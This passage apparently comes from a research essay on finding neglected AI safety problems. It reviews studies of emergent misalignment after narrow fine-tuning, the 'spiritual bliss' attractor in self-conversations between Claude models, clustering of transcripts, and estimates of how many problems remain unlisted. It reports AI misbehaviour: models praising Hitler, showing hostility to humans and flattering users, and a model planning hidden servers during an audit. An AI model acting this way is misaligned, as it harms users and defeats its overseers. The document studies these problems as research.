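In the most informative comparison, the user asks for the flawed code for a security class. The code is much the same, but the misalignment disappears. This suggests that the misalignment depends on what the answers imply about the assistant's attitude to the user.

Before releasing the paper, the team prepared for the objection that the result was obvious. They gave researchers who did not know the results a long list of possible findings that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. After publication, a number of people on Twitter did claim that the result was obvious. Such a survey is an easy way to confirm that an observation is an anomaly, but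 it has to be done before the results are public.

### Competing explanations

Researchers soon found the effect in other models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk given two months after the paper appeared, Evans (2025) reported that it was stronger in the newer GPT-4.1 and also occurred in reasoning models. A team at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports, and got malicious answers about 40% of the time.

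Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a cause inside the model in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law or car maintenance produced broad misalignment in each case, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into simpler features. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, strengthened each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

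The feature they called the "toxic persona" was the most effective. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in misaligned models. On this account, a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, and narrow fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens an unpleasant one. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models and traced them to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

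Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think that talk of personas makes the effect sound more mysterious than it is. They measured how close each test prompt was to the fine-tuning data in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. Closer prompts tended to get more "evil" answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation between distance and evilness of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activity before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores after it.

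In three of the four datasets that Li and colleagues used, prompts that left the model more freedom also tended to lie closer to the training data, so distance from that data may partly stand in for how much freedom a prompt leaves. Their judge's scores correlated only moderately with human scores, at about 0.60.

The two accounts are less opposed than they look. Li and colleagues argue that the model does not switch completely to an evil persona, partly because a model told to be evil shows no such link with distance. Wang and colleagues claim only that fine-tuning amplifies certain features, and it could amplify them more for prompts that resemble the training data. The experiments also support different kinds of claim, since strengthening a feature and watching the behaviour change gives evidence about causes, while a correlation with distance helps predict which prompts will be affected.

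Li and colleagues also extracted a "misalignment direction" from each fine-tuned model, meaning the typical difference in internal activity that goes with misaligned answers. In one model family, the directions learned from medical and financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical). The directions from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04), and removing the code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. "Emergent misalignment" may therefore cover several mechanisms that researchers grouped together because the answers sound alike.

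### Measuring it

Papers on emergent misalignment use different rules for counting misaligned answers. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) follows the common rule that an answer is misaligned if a judge scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) sets the alignment cut-off at 50 and discards answers that score below 30 for coherence. An answer that scores 40 for alignment and 60 for coherence is therefore misaligned under the second rule but not the first.

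*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark, EMERGE, to replace such single rates. The paper defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour that is caused by fine-tuning, that appears on prompts and with content outside the training subject, and that is not just a loss of ability. EMERGE measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and hostility to humans.

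| Study | Prompts | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| *Inoculation Prompting* | 8 open questions, 100 answers to each | Answers below 50 for alignment |
| Wang and colleagues | 44 prompts | Malicious intent, or promotion of illegal or unethical acts |
| Li and colleagues | 822 real user prompts that allow an evil answer | Average "evilness" from 0 to 100 |
| Domingues and colleagues | 3,202 items across eight behaviours | Change in each behaviour after fine-tuning |

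Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on 13 fine-tuning datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could misbehave in quite different ways. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a comparison model on the same prompts with good answers, which helps separate the effect of the bad answers from that of the subject matter. They ran each combination only once, so some of the differences between models could be noise. EMERGE also covers a fixed list of eight behaviours. The original discovery depended on someone asking an unplanned question, and a laboratory that ran only EMERGE could miss a behaviour that isn't on the list.

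### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

The system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) contains an anomaly whose importance is much less clear. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and told them little more than that they were free to do as they liked. In 90–100% of these conversations, the copies were soon discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emojis or long stretches of silence.

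Anthropic counted words and emojis in 200 of these conversations. The word "consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic calls this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a system tends to drift into from different starting points. The company describes the pattern as "remarkably strong and unexpected" and says nobody trained the model to behave this way.

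The pattern depends partly on the set-up. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually with thanks and before anything spiritual came up. But the pattern also appeared unprompted in automated tests for misalignment, which gave the model specific tasks, some of them harmful. About 13% of those interactions reached the state within 50 turns. In one, where an automated auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, the model began by planning a network of hidden servers and ended with lines about a gateless gate.

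Earlier, *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) described how a user could steer Claude 3 towards spiritual themes with "modest coaxing", and people had posted examples online, which Anthropic's card links to. These earlier signs are weaker evidence, because a user who coaxes a model may be supplying the theme. Anthropic put its own account in the chapter on possible model welfare, where a reader searching for safety problems might not look.

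#### What might cause it

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes one proposed explanation, recursive amplification, in which each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies and the effect builds over many turns. If this is right, models with other tendencies should drift toward different states.

*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) suggests a different explanation, self-reference. Its experiments had a single model attend repeatedly to its own processing, and the model then produced first-person reports of experience. Two copies of a model with nothing else to discuss may do something similar. If so, the pattern should weaken when the copies have a subject other than themselves.

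Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Conversations between copies of the same model ended in a region typical of that model, and repeated runs returned to similar regions. This fits the idea that small tendencies build up, but it does not rule out self-reference as the cause of the spiritual content.

One of their statistics is weaker evidence than it seems. They divide the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own endpoints, and treat values above 1 as a sign of separation. If *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the spreads of the two groups and *D* is the distance between their centres, the score equals

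(*W*₁ + *W*₂ + *D*²) / *W*₁,

which cannot be less than 1. Two models with identical sets of endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight models for which they report a score are below that. The repeated runs are better evidence.

#### No agreed measure

*Mapping Claude's Spiritual Bliss Attractor*, an unreviewed preprint, divides the progression into six phases based on 1,500 conversations. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, used a similar scale and counted the last two phases as bliss. For each of seven models, they ran five 60-message conversations between copies of the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B settled into the state, whereas Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The pattern therefore extends beyond Anthropic's models but is not common to all of them. Claude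 Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge that assigned the phases.

Nobody has agreed on what counts as reaching the state, and the figures change as people repeat them. Ko and Geiping write that more than 90% of the conversations went through the whole progression to symbolic communication. Anthropic's card gives that figure for the early talk about consciousness and uses only "most" for the later spiritual themes.

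Anthropic's own later figures use a different measure. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third-party summary of part of the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven models and recorded the main topic of each conversation. Consciousness was the most common main topic for Claude Opus 4, at about 35% of conversations. This is consistent with the earlier 90–100%, because a conversation can include a topic without being mainly about it, but plotting the two figures on one graph would falsely suggest a steep decline.

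The same summary lists two behaviours that have even fewer established terms. The most common topic was "performativity" for Claude Opus 4.6, at about 46%, and "meta-conversation", or talk about the conversation itself, for Claude Haiku 4.5, at about 50%. Performativity presumably means discussing whether the models' words are sincere or a performance. That might be related to models behaving differently when they think they are being tested, or newer models may just have learned to speak more warily about consciousness. Topic counts cannot distinguish these possibilities, and there is no standard test that could.

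#### Why one anomaly became a field and the other did not

Other teams have reproduced both effects, so reproducibility does not explain the difference. Emergent misalignment was obviously bad because the model recommended harmful acts, and other researchers could repeat the experiment while changing one part of the data. It is still unclear what problem the bliss pattern would be a symptom of.

It may be a harmless case of small biases growing when AI systems talk to each other, in which case other biases could grow into something worse. It may also show that models lose track of their tasks in long conversations. This drift seems desirable when the task is to build a hidden network, but it would be a fault in a system that schedules hospital appointments. The behavior may also matter for the model's welfare. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to interpret the transcripts, it described the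 state as a possible form of wellbeing, if any kind of experience is present.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that reaching bliss might help with safety. After the conversations, they gave the models 300 harmful requests. Safe answers became more common, and the increase was larger after conversations that had reached bliss. But most of the conversations that reached bliss came from Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, while most of the others came from GPT-4.1 nano and Grok, so differences between the models may explain the result. A conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek harder to misuse. The researchers are cautious about crediting bliss for the improvement.

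Each interpretation needs its own measurement, since counting Sanskrit words would test neither. To test whether biases grow, researchers could plant a mild bias in one copy and track its strength. To test whether models lose track of tasks, they could count how often a model abandons legitimate work, whatever it talks about afterwards.

### Grouping behaviour without preset labels

Nobody can read millions of conversations in search of oddities, but software can group them without a list of behaviours to look for. It typically turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content end up close together. It then looks for dense groups, and a language model names each one. Arb Research's reviewers had little success clustering papers, but the method may work better on repeated behaviour in transcripts.

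*One note in three* (2026), a study of three AI scribes, which write up medical consultations for doctors, describes its method in full. The researchers put a fixed phrase about failure modes before every error description so that the software would group errors by type rather than by medical topic. They required at least ten errors to form a group and did not assign errors that fitted no group. For each of the 17 groups, a language model read the 20 most typical errors and proposed a name and a place in the overall scheme, of which only the third level came from the data.

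These choices are reasonable, but each affects what the method can find. A new kind of failure that occurred nine times could not form a group. One that occurred more often might still end up in a larger group without affecting that group's name, because the model based the name only on typical cases.

*ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) applies similar software to 1,891 machine-learning papers. Raising the minimum group size from 10 to 40 reduced the number of groups from 31 to 6. At every setting tested, about 40% to 49% of the papers belonged to no group. A sample of these ungrouped papers is worth reading when looking for unnamed problems, since rare and unfamiliar cases are likely to end up there.

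Having a language model do all the sorting can be worse. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4.1 to give each conversation an existing label or a new one. The labels changed with the order of the conversations, and the model put an entire shopping dataset under "Online Shopping and Purchase". The researchers' own clustering method gave stable groups on all but two datasets. That stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the groups are correct.

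Some tools filter conversations before grouping them. For the Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic used Clio, its privacy-preserving tool for analysing conversations, on 250,000 transcripts from early testing. Clio picked out conversations in which the model seemed distressed (1,382) or very happy (1,787), then grouped each set by apparent cause. Philosophical exchanges about consciousness made up 3.87% of the happy conversations, or about 69, which suggests that anything like the bliss pattern was rare in ordinary use.

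The causes were left open, but the two emotions were fixed in advance, so the filter would have removed any conversation in which the model was strangely flat or evasive before the grouping began. The filter's accuracy also matters, because if it wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 200 as distressed, it would produce about 1,250 false cases, nearly as many as the total it found.

Automated audits can reveal more because another AI system plays the user and can follow up on odd replies, but somebody has to decide what that system should look for. To study when Claude ends conversations, Anthropic created 850 simulated users in 18 categories, such as abusive behaviour and requests for legal advice. The bliss pattern appeared in audits designed to find other things, presumably because somebody read or searched the transcripts for more than the intended result.

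Wang and colleagues also started without labels, ranking features by how much their activity rose. But to decide which features matter, they needed a behaviour, a grader to recognise it and prompts that bring it out. The method can therefore help explain an anomaly somebody has already noticed, but is less suited to finding a new one.

Biologists have a good way to test such tools. *A Semi-Supervised Pipeline for Generalized Behavior Discovery from Animal-Borne Motion Time Series* (2026) describes software that looks for new behaviours in data from sensors attached to animals. The researchers remove one known behaviour from the labelled examples, leave it in the unlabelled data and check whether the software finds it. In a control test, the unlabelled data contain nothing new, so any behaviour the software reports as new is a false alarm.

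A developer could do the same with transcripts by removing every reference to sycophancy from a tool's instructions and examples, then checking whether the tool groups sycophantic conversations together. The language model that names the groups would still have learned the word in training, so the test would probably make the tool look better than it is at finding problems that have no name.

### Artefacts, survivors and failed leads

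Some anomalies disappear on inspection. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost at once. The researchers later found that differences in answer length explained most of this effect. Once they had equalised the lengths, further training could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. Wang and colleagues had also reported that about 200 good examples quickly reversed emergent misalignment. The finding about length is a reason to repeat their experiment with answers of equal length, though it does not show that their result was an artefact.

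The format of the data can also matter more than its content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. This reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5% across all the models and datasets they tested. A team that happened to choose the less effective format could have found almost nothing and stopped investigating.

The method also covers only present systems, so it cannot replace reasoning about future ones. Even in present systems, it mostly reveals strange behaviour by the model. If someone asks for help with an apology and gets a good one, the transcript looks normal. The loss of judgement that the family mediator noticed would show up in the person, perhaps months later, so clustering the transcripts would not find it.

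Emergent misalignment makes the method look good partly because following up the anomaly led to a real finding. An odd self-rating that turned out to be a formatting error would go unreported. To learn how often anomalies lead to real findings, researchers would need to start a record of each one before they know the outcome. Each record would include the observation, the date, how surprising other researchers found it, the checks that followed and the reason for stopping. Researchers could collect the surprise ratings with a survey like Betley and colleagues'.

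Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team logged 200 oddities over several years. It could not reproduce 120, found familiar explanations for 50, confirmed 24 as real but could not explain them, and traced 6 to a new safety problem. The hit rate would be at least 3%, or 15% if all the unexplained cases eventually proved important. The bliss pattern would still be among the unexplained cases more than a year after Anthropic reported it. If the team published only its 6 successes, the hit rate would look like 100%.

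Such a record would not show what the team had overlooked. To find that out, the team would have to take problems that other people found later and check whether the papers it had read contained early signs of them. Companies would also have to contribute, because only they know which anomalies their staff investigated but did not publish. A system card could list these in a short table, with the reason for dropping each one.

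## Checking whether a candidate is new, real and neglected

An empty row in a coverage matrix, a mediator's remark or an odd result in an appendix is only a candidate problem. Before anyone pays for research on it, an investigator should ask whether someone is already studying it under another name, whether it is distinct from known problems, whether it would matter and through what steps, and whether researchers have a good reason to leave it alone. Asking in this order saves effort because a few days of reading can end an inquiry that would otherwise need an experiment.

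### Is someone already studying it under another name?

A survey can make a topic look neglected when it isn't because of where it searches, as well as the words it uses. In six years of conference papers, Silva found only 2 mainly about "control" (getting useful work out of AI systems that may be untrustworthy), whereas Arb Research lists 22 outputs on it for 2025 alone. Silva left out workshops, preprints and industry reports, which probably contain most of the missing work.

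Searching more places won't help if the relevant papers use unfamiliar words, so the investigator also needs methods that don't depend on a name, such as following citations from a few relevant papers. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align" and found 2,666. Following citations from 11 influential papers added 117 more. Some of the 117 may have used these keywords, because the citation step was meant to catch work that had not been peer reviewed.

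Software can also rank papers by how close their embeddings are to that of a description the investigator writes. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings **a** and **b** is cosine similarity,

cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖),

which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. No word has to match exactly, but wording still affects the ranking. A description full of terms like "oversight" and "misaligned" will tend to bring up safety papers. It helps to describe the candidate several times, as a psychologist, a lawyer and an engineer might, and to search with each version.

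The investigator should also test the search on a problem with a known literature, such as the eight works on thinking and skills that Chalkidis and Søgaard describe. If searching for a plain description of skill loss returns only two of them in the top 50 results, finding nothing on a new candidate is weak evidence that no one has studied it.

#### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

An investigator can also search for the mechanism by writing the candidate as a chain (A changes B, and B changes C) and looking for each link separately. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published the model case in 1986.

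In Raynaud's syndrome, small blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much, usually in the cold. According to *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later search tool, Swanson found reports that patients' blood was unusually viscous and their red cells unusually stiff. He then searched the research on such blood factors for titles that did not mention Raynaud's, and found that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. Nobody had published the obvious conclusion that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

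In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) call two literatures complementary if together they reveal something that neither reveals alone, and noninteractive if neither cites the other and no other paper cites both. When both conditions hold, the connection may have gone unnoticed. They admit that someone may have thought of it without publishing it, and they do not treat a chain of findings linking A to C as proof that A affects C.

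Checking whether a candidate is real takes a separate test. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or an olive-oil placebo. Swanson quoted its conclusion that fish oil may help patients tolerate cold and delay attacks. The trial was small, but other researchers ran it, and it supported a hypothesis that Swanson had formed entirely from reading.

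Small and Garfield (1989), both citation experts, thought Swanson had given up on citation methods too soon. In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, they pointed out that he had looked only for links of one or two steps. A longer path through a third group of papers, on blood, might connect the other two. They conceded that longer paths produce more hypotheses but thought this might be a good thing. If each paper links to 30 others and none overlap, three steps lead to 27,000 papers.

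Automated searches for mechanisms have the same problem. When *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked topics by how many relationships they shared with Raynaud's, fish oil came 1,025th, and few people would have read that far. The paper notes that Swanson had not done an open-ended search of this kind, so the ranking is not a fair test of his method. Someone checking a candidate also has an easier task, because they already have both ends of the chain and only need to find what connects them.

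Some connections come only from shared vocabulary. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) describes how Swanson and Smalheiser's software removed many of these with a list of several thousand words to ignore. For AI papers, the list would have to include "model", "agent" and "training". Bekhuis also notes that developers usually test such software by checking whether it can repeat Swanson's early discoveries, which is little evidence of how well it would work in another field.

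If a search for the mechanism shows that someone has already studied the whole chain, there is no real gap, and the investigator should share the name and references. If it shows that separate groups have each studied one link, as with fish oil, the gap remains and the candidate has better support than before.

#### Safety and ethics papers

AI safety and AI ethics are good places to look for duplicated work, because researchers in the two fields study the same systems and often ignore each other's work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. One of the two researchers labelled each paper's title and abstract with up to three risks from a list that combined risks from both fields.

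AI ethics and AI safety researchers describe several of the same problems in different words. Both worry that nobody can tell why a system produced a given output. Ethics researchers write about missing or useless explanations for people affected by automated decisions, while safety researchers write about "mechanistic interpretability", which means working out what happens inside the model. Both also study what happens when a system is given data unlike its training data, but safety researchers usually measure the loss of performance and ethics researchers the loss of fairness.

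Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field. There could therefore be many false gaps, but these figures don't show how many, since a paper on a technical attack may have no reason to cite work on ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that one field can "rediscover" the other's concepts without citing them, but they don't count cases.

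The percentage also makes the scores look more certain than they are. When the two researchers scored 272 of the papers, they agreed only modestly with the model (kappa 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures do not measure independent agreement. Only 100 of the 272 papers were randomly sampled from those the model had called disengaged. If the model misclassified 1% of all the papers it called disengaged, about 34 papers would move to another category, more than the 32 that the study classes as openly hostile to the other field.

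Silva found that of 254 papers that deal substantially with race, 245 describe racial harm in the language of ethics, 3 use the language of safety, alone or with that of ethics, and 6 use neither. Some of the 254 report that toxicity filters, hate-speech classifiers and alignment training harm speakers of African American English. These harms are side effects of safety measures, but a search for "safety failures" would probably miss them.

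Silva also found that safety abstracts tend to describe what the model does, using words like "jailbreak" and "attacks", while ethics abstracts describe who is affected, using words like "groups" and "bias". An investigator should therefore describe a candidate both ways before searching. The counts are limited because a language model coded the vocabulary from abstracts alone. Silva had it code the vocabulary separately from each paper's field, but the model seems to have had access to the field, which could have influenced its answers. It did not code race in any papers it had classed as reliability research or general machine learning.

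#### When the name matches and the problem doesn't

Finding the right name in a paper can also be misleading, because the same term can mean different things in different documents. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collects 831 measures for reducing AI risk from 13 well-known frameworks, standards and proposed laws. All 13 documents discuss risk management, but where they define it, the definitions differ. Some include governance, and others emphasise monitoring after a system is in use. "Red teaming", which broadly means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, also refers to different methods, and views differ on who should use them.

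An investigator who checks only the name may drop a good candidate because a paper about a different problem appears to cover it. Before counting a paper as a match, they should check that it describes the same cause and outcome. Saeri and colleagues chose prominent documents and did not search systematically, so other documents may use terms either more or less consistently.

### A different problem or a different label?

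If the search finds no study of the candidate but several of something similar, the investigator can ask whether the candidate would still occur if researchers completely solved the nearest known problem.

Conflicts between safeguards pass this test. The papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed include a report that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups, and a proof that making learning both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. Even if a toxicity filter and a defence against attacks each worked perfectly by its own team's standard, they might interfere with each other in the same product, and neither team would discover this by testing only its own safeguard.

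A candidate is not new if anything that would solve a known problem would also solve it. Adding it as a separate problem would divide the literature further, so the investigator should list its name as a synonym for the known problem, where later searches can find it.

Measurements can help where they exist, even makeshift ones. Suppose people answer one questionnaire about the candidate and another about the known problem. Random error makes the correlation between their scores, *r*, look weaker than it is, and a standard correction is

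*r*\* = *r* / √(*r*₁*r*₂),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reliabilities of the two questionnaires. If *r* is 0.72 and both reliabilities are 0.8, the corrected value is 0.9, and the questionnaires are measuring nearly the same thing. With an *r* of 0.4 it would be 0.5, which leaves room for two problems. A high value is not conclusive, because one cause can produce two separate harms, as smoking does.

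Many candidates will be special cases of known problems. A special case deserves its own heading if it needs its own remedy or affects people whom work on the general problem doesn't cover. Otherwise it can go under the general problem's heading.

### Would it matter, and through what steps?

A candidate can be new and distinct but still do little harm. The investigator should write it out as a threat model and look for evidence for each step, including evidence that the first event happens.

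The accident investigator in the invented panel reported that two AI checkers had missed the same error because both came from one model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a similar worry in an ethics paper, which warns that AI agents built from some of the same components could fail in the same ways. The harm depends on how often the checkers' mistakes coincide. If each misses a share *p* of errors and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

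*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If each checker misses 5% of errors, two independent checkers would together let through 25 of every 10,000. They would let through about 260 if their misses had a correlation of 0.5, and 500 if they always missed the same errors. A company that assumed independence could underestimate the number of missed errors by a factor of 10 or 20.

The calculation covers only one step. Serious harm also requires companies to use checkers that share a model, rely on them instead of a person, and apply them to work where a missed error is dangerous. Each of these conditions is easy to investigate. A developer could estimate *ρ* directly by planting errors in a sample of work. If *ρ* were near zero, the candidate would lose most of its importance.

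Slow or diffuse harms are harder to assess, but the investigator can at least find the step with the least support and test it first. People disagree about whether an obscure problem should take priority over a familiar one, but the answer does not affect whether the harm is real.

### Do researchers have a good reason to leave it alone?

Even after a candidate has passed the other checks, a low count of papers does not necessarily mean it is neglected. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their own data this way. Only 9 of their 831 measures, from 5 of the 13 documents, concern methods for making models follow human values and intentions. But Silva found 398 papers mainly about alignment training, 18% of the safety papers in that survey. The people who write risk frameworks rarely mention alignment methods, although many researchers study them.

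It would be easy to make the same mistake about checkers that share a model. Among the 163 papers that connect AI safety and AI ethics, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six on whether AI systems that are safe individually are also safe together. That count is weak evidence of how many people study the problem, since it leaves out papers that don't connect the two fields. Silva counted 19 papers with multi-agent safety as their main subject.

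Even when a problem really is neglected, there may be good reasons for it. Researchers may think the problem is unimportant, see no way to make progress yet, or expect other work to solve it. The investigator should ask people who are well placed to study the problem why they aren't doing so, especially anyone who started and then stopped.

Their answers should be specific enough to check. Someone who thinks the problem is unimportant should say which step in the threat model fails. Someone who sees no way forward should name what is missing, such as access to company data or a usable measure, so that the investigator can set the candidate aside and return to it if that becomes available. Someone who expects other work to solve the problem should say what result that work would have to achieve.

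If safety researchers say that a problem belongs to ethics, and ethics researchers say that it belongs to safety, this suggests that the neglect is a mistake, because neither group's reason for ignoring the problem would hold up if the two groups discussed it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe collaborations in which safety and ethics researchers divide up the work without asking how the parts affect each other, so problems between the two fields are missed.

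Conflicts between safeguards may be an example of this. Of the 59 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh credit with seriously connecting AI safety and AI ethics, none works on robustness to attack, compared with about 20% of the disengaged papers. This separation doesn't show that the conflicts are important, but it may explain why nobody has mapped them.

### The mediator's observation

The mediator's remark about clients who can no longer tell when they owe an apology is invented, but much of the relevant research is real. The investigator should decide in advance what would end the inquiry, because people can easily become attached to a candidate after weeks of work on it.

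| Question | Result that would make the investigator drop the candidate |
|---|---|
| Is someone studying it under another name? | A study has already followed people who let an assistant write their apologies and tested their judgement without it |
| Is it distinct? | The effect disappears when the assistant tells users plainly that they are at fault |
| Would it matter? | A trial rules out a loss of judgement of 0.3 standard deviations or more |
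| Is the neglect a mistake? | Researchers can show that a step in the threat model fails, or that work under way will settle the question |

"Apology" is a poor search term, so the investigator describes the mechanism instead. Someone asks an assistant about a quarrel, the assistant takes their side or writes the apology for them, and the person gets less practice in judging their own conduct. This description suggests searching for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user, and emotional over-reliance on AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the first as a safety risk and the second as an ethics risk.

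Searching for "sycophancy", the investigator would find the paper by Myra Cheng and colleagues that Arb Research filed under "Other evals". In its experiments, people who discussed a conflict with a flattering assistant became less willing to repair it and more convinced that they were right. The mediator's observation is therefore less new than it seemed. But the experiments measured people's attitudes soon after the conversation, while the mediator is describing a lasting loss in people who have handed over the whole task. Unless the search also finds a study of that loss, the investigator can keep a narrower version of the candidate.

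The candidate may still not be a separate problem. If recognising one's own fault is a skill, losing it through disuse is a special case of deskilling. Or the assistant's flattery may cause all the harm, in which case work on sycophancy would solve the problem. A trial could test these explanations by randomly assigning people to write their own apologies, use an ordinary assistant, or use one that tells them when they are at fault. After three months, everyone would read accounts of quarrels, without an assistant, and judge who owed an apology. If only the group with the ordinary assistant did worse than the people who wrote their own, flattery would be the likely cause and the candidate would belong under sycophancy. If both groups with assistants did worse, it would belong under deskilling, perhaps with its own heading.

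The trial should be large enough to detect the smallest effect that matters. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, each group needs about 16/*d*² people, where *d* is that effect in standard deviations. If *d* is 0.3, that means about 180 people per group, or 540 across the three groups. If the assistants made no difference, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between two groups would typically run from about −0.2 to 0.2. That would rule out an effect of 0.3 but not a very small one, which could still add up across millions of users. Choosing 0.3 is a judgement, so the investigator should justify it before seeing any results.

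Before paying for the trial, the investigator should ask psychologists and people who study sycophancy why nobody has run it. They might reply that a mediator sees only people already in serious disputes, who were bad at recognising fault long before they had assistants. This is a strong objection, but assigning people at random in the trial would address it. They might also say that companies change their assistants so often that a three-month result would soon be out of date, which would be a reason to run a shorter trial first. If they say another team is already collecting the same data, the investigator should wait for the results.

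## Estimating how many problems remain unlisted

Checking a candidate problem can show that it is new and real, but not how many other problems nobody has suggested. Ecologists estimate the number of uncaught fish in a lake from how often they catch the same fish twice, and researchers can apply the same arithmetic to lists of problems.

### Two lists and their overlap

Suppose a biologist nets 200 fish, marks them and puts them back. A week later she nets 150, of which 30 have marks. Marked fish make up a fifth of the second catch, so they probably make up about a fifth of all the fish in the lake, which would then hold about 1,000. If *n*₁ is the size of the first catch, *n*₂ the size of the second and *m* the number of fish in both, the estimated total is

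*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches. The same method can be applied to lists of AI risks made by different people. If one team lists 40 problems, another lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The teams have found 50 distinct problems, so about 10 seem to be missing.

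The formula assumes that no fish arrive or leave between catches, that marks don't fall off, that catching a fish once doesn't change its chance of being caught again, and that every fish is equally easy to catch. Lists of AI problems can violate all four assumptions. New systems create new problems after the first team has finished. Two teams may describe the same problem so differently that nobody notices the match. The second team may have read the first team's list. Problems with names are also much easier to list than problems without them.

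The estimate is also unstable when the overlap, *m*, is small, and it is undefined when *m* is 0. Chapman's version, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, avoids dividing by zero and is less biased in small samples.

### What single mentions reveal

With more than two lists, the problems that hardly anyone mentions are the most informative. The Good–Turing estimate uses them to find the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. If *n* is the total number of observations and *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, that chance is about

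*f*₁ / *n*.

To see why, suppose each of the *n* observations in turn had come last. It would have been the first of its kind only if no other observation was of that kind, which is true of *f*₁ of them.

The Chao2 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives a total number of kinds instead of a probability. Let *t* be the number of lists, *S* the number of distinct problems on them, *Q*₁ the number of problems that appear on exactly one list, and *Q*₂ the number that appear on exactly two. The estimated total is

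*S* + ((*t* − 1)/*t*) × *Q*₁² / (2*Q*₂).

The second term is the estimated number of problems on no list. It is large when many problems appear once and few appear twice, because this suggests that many others were missed.

The expert panel described earlier had 40 participants and produced about 80 distinct suggestions. Each participant's suggestions can be treated as one list. Suppose that participants made 120 mentions, with 55 suggestions coming from one person, 15 from two people and 10 from three or more. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next mention would be new is then 55/120, or about 46%. The Chao2 estimate of the total number of problems is about 178, which means the panel would have missed about 98.

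### When half the problems have no name

Suppose there are 100 problems, 50 with names and 50 without. Two people independently make lists. Each list includes any given named problem with probability 0.8 and any given unnamed problem with probability 0.1. We use invented numbers here so that we can compare the estimate with the true number.

| | Named | Unnamed | Total |
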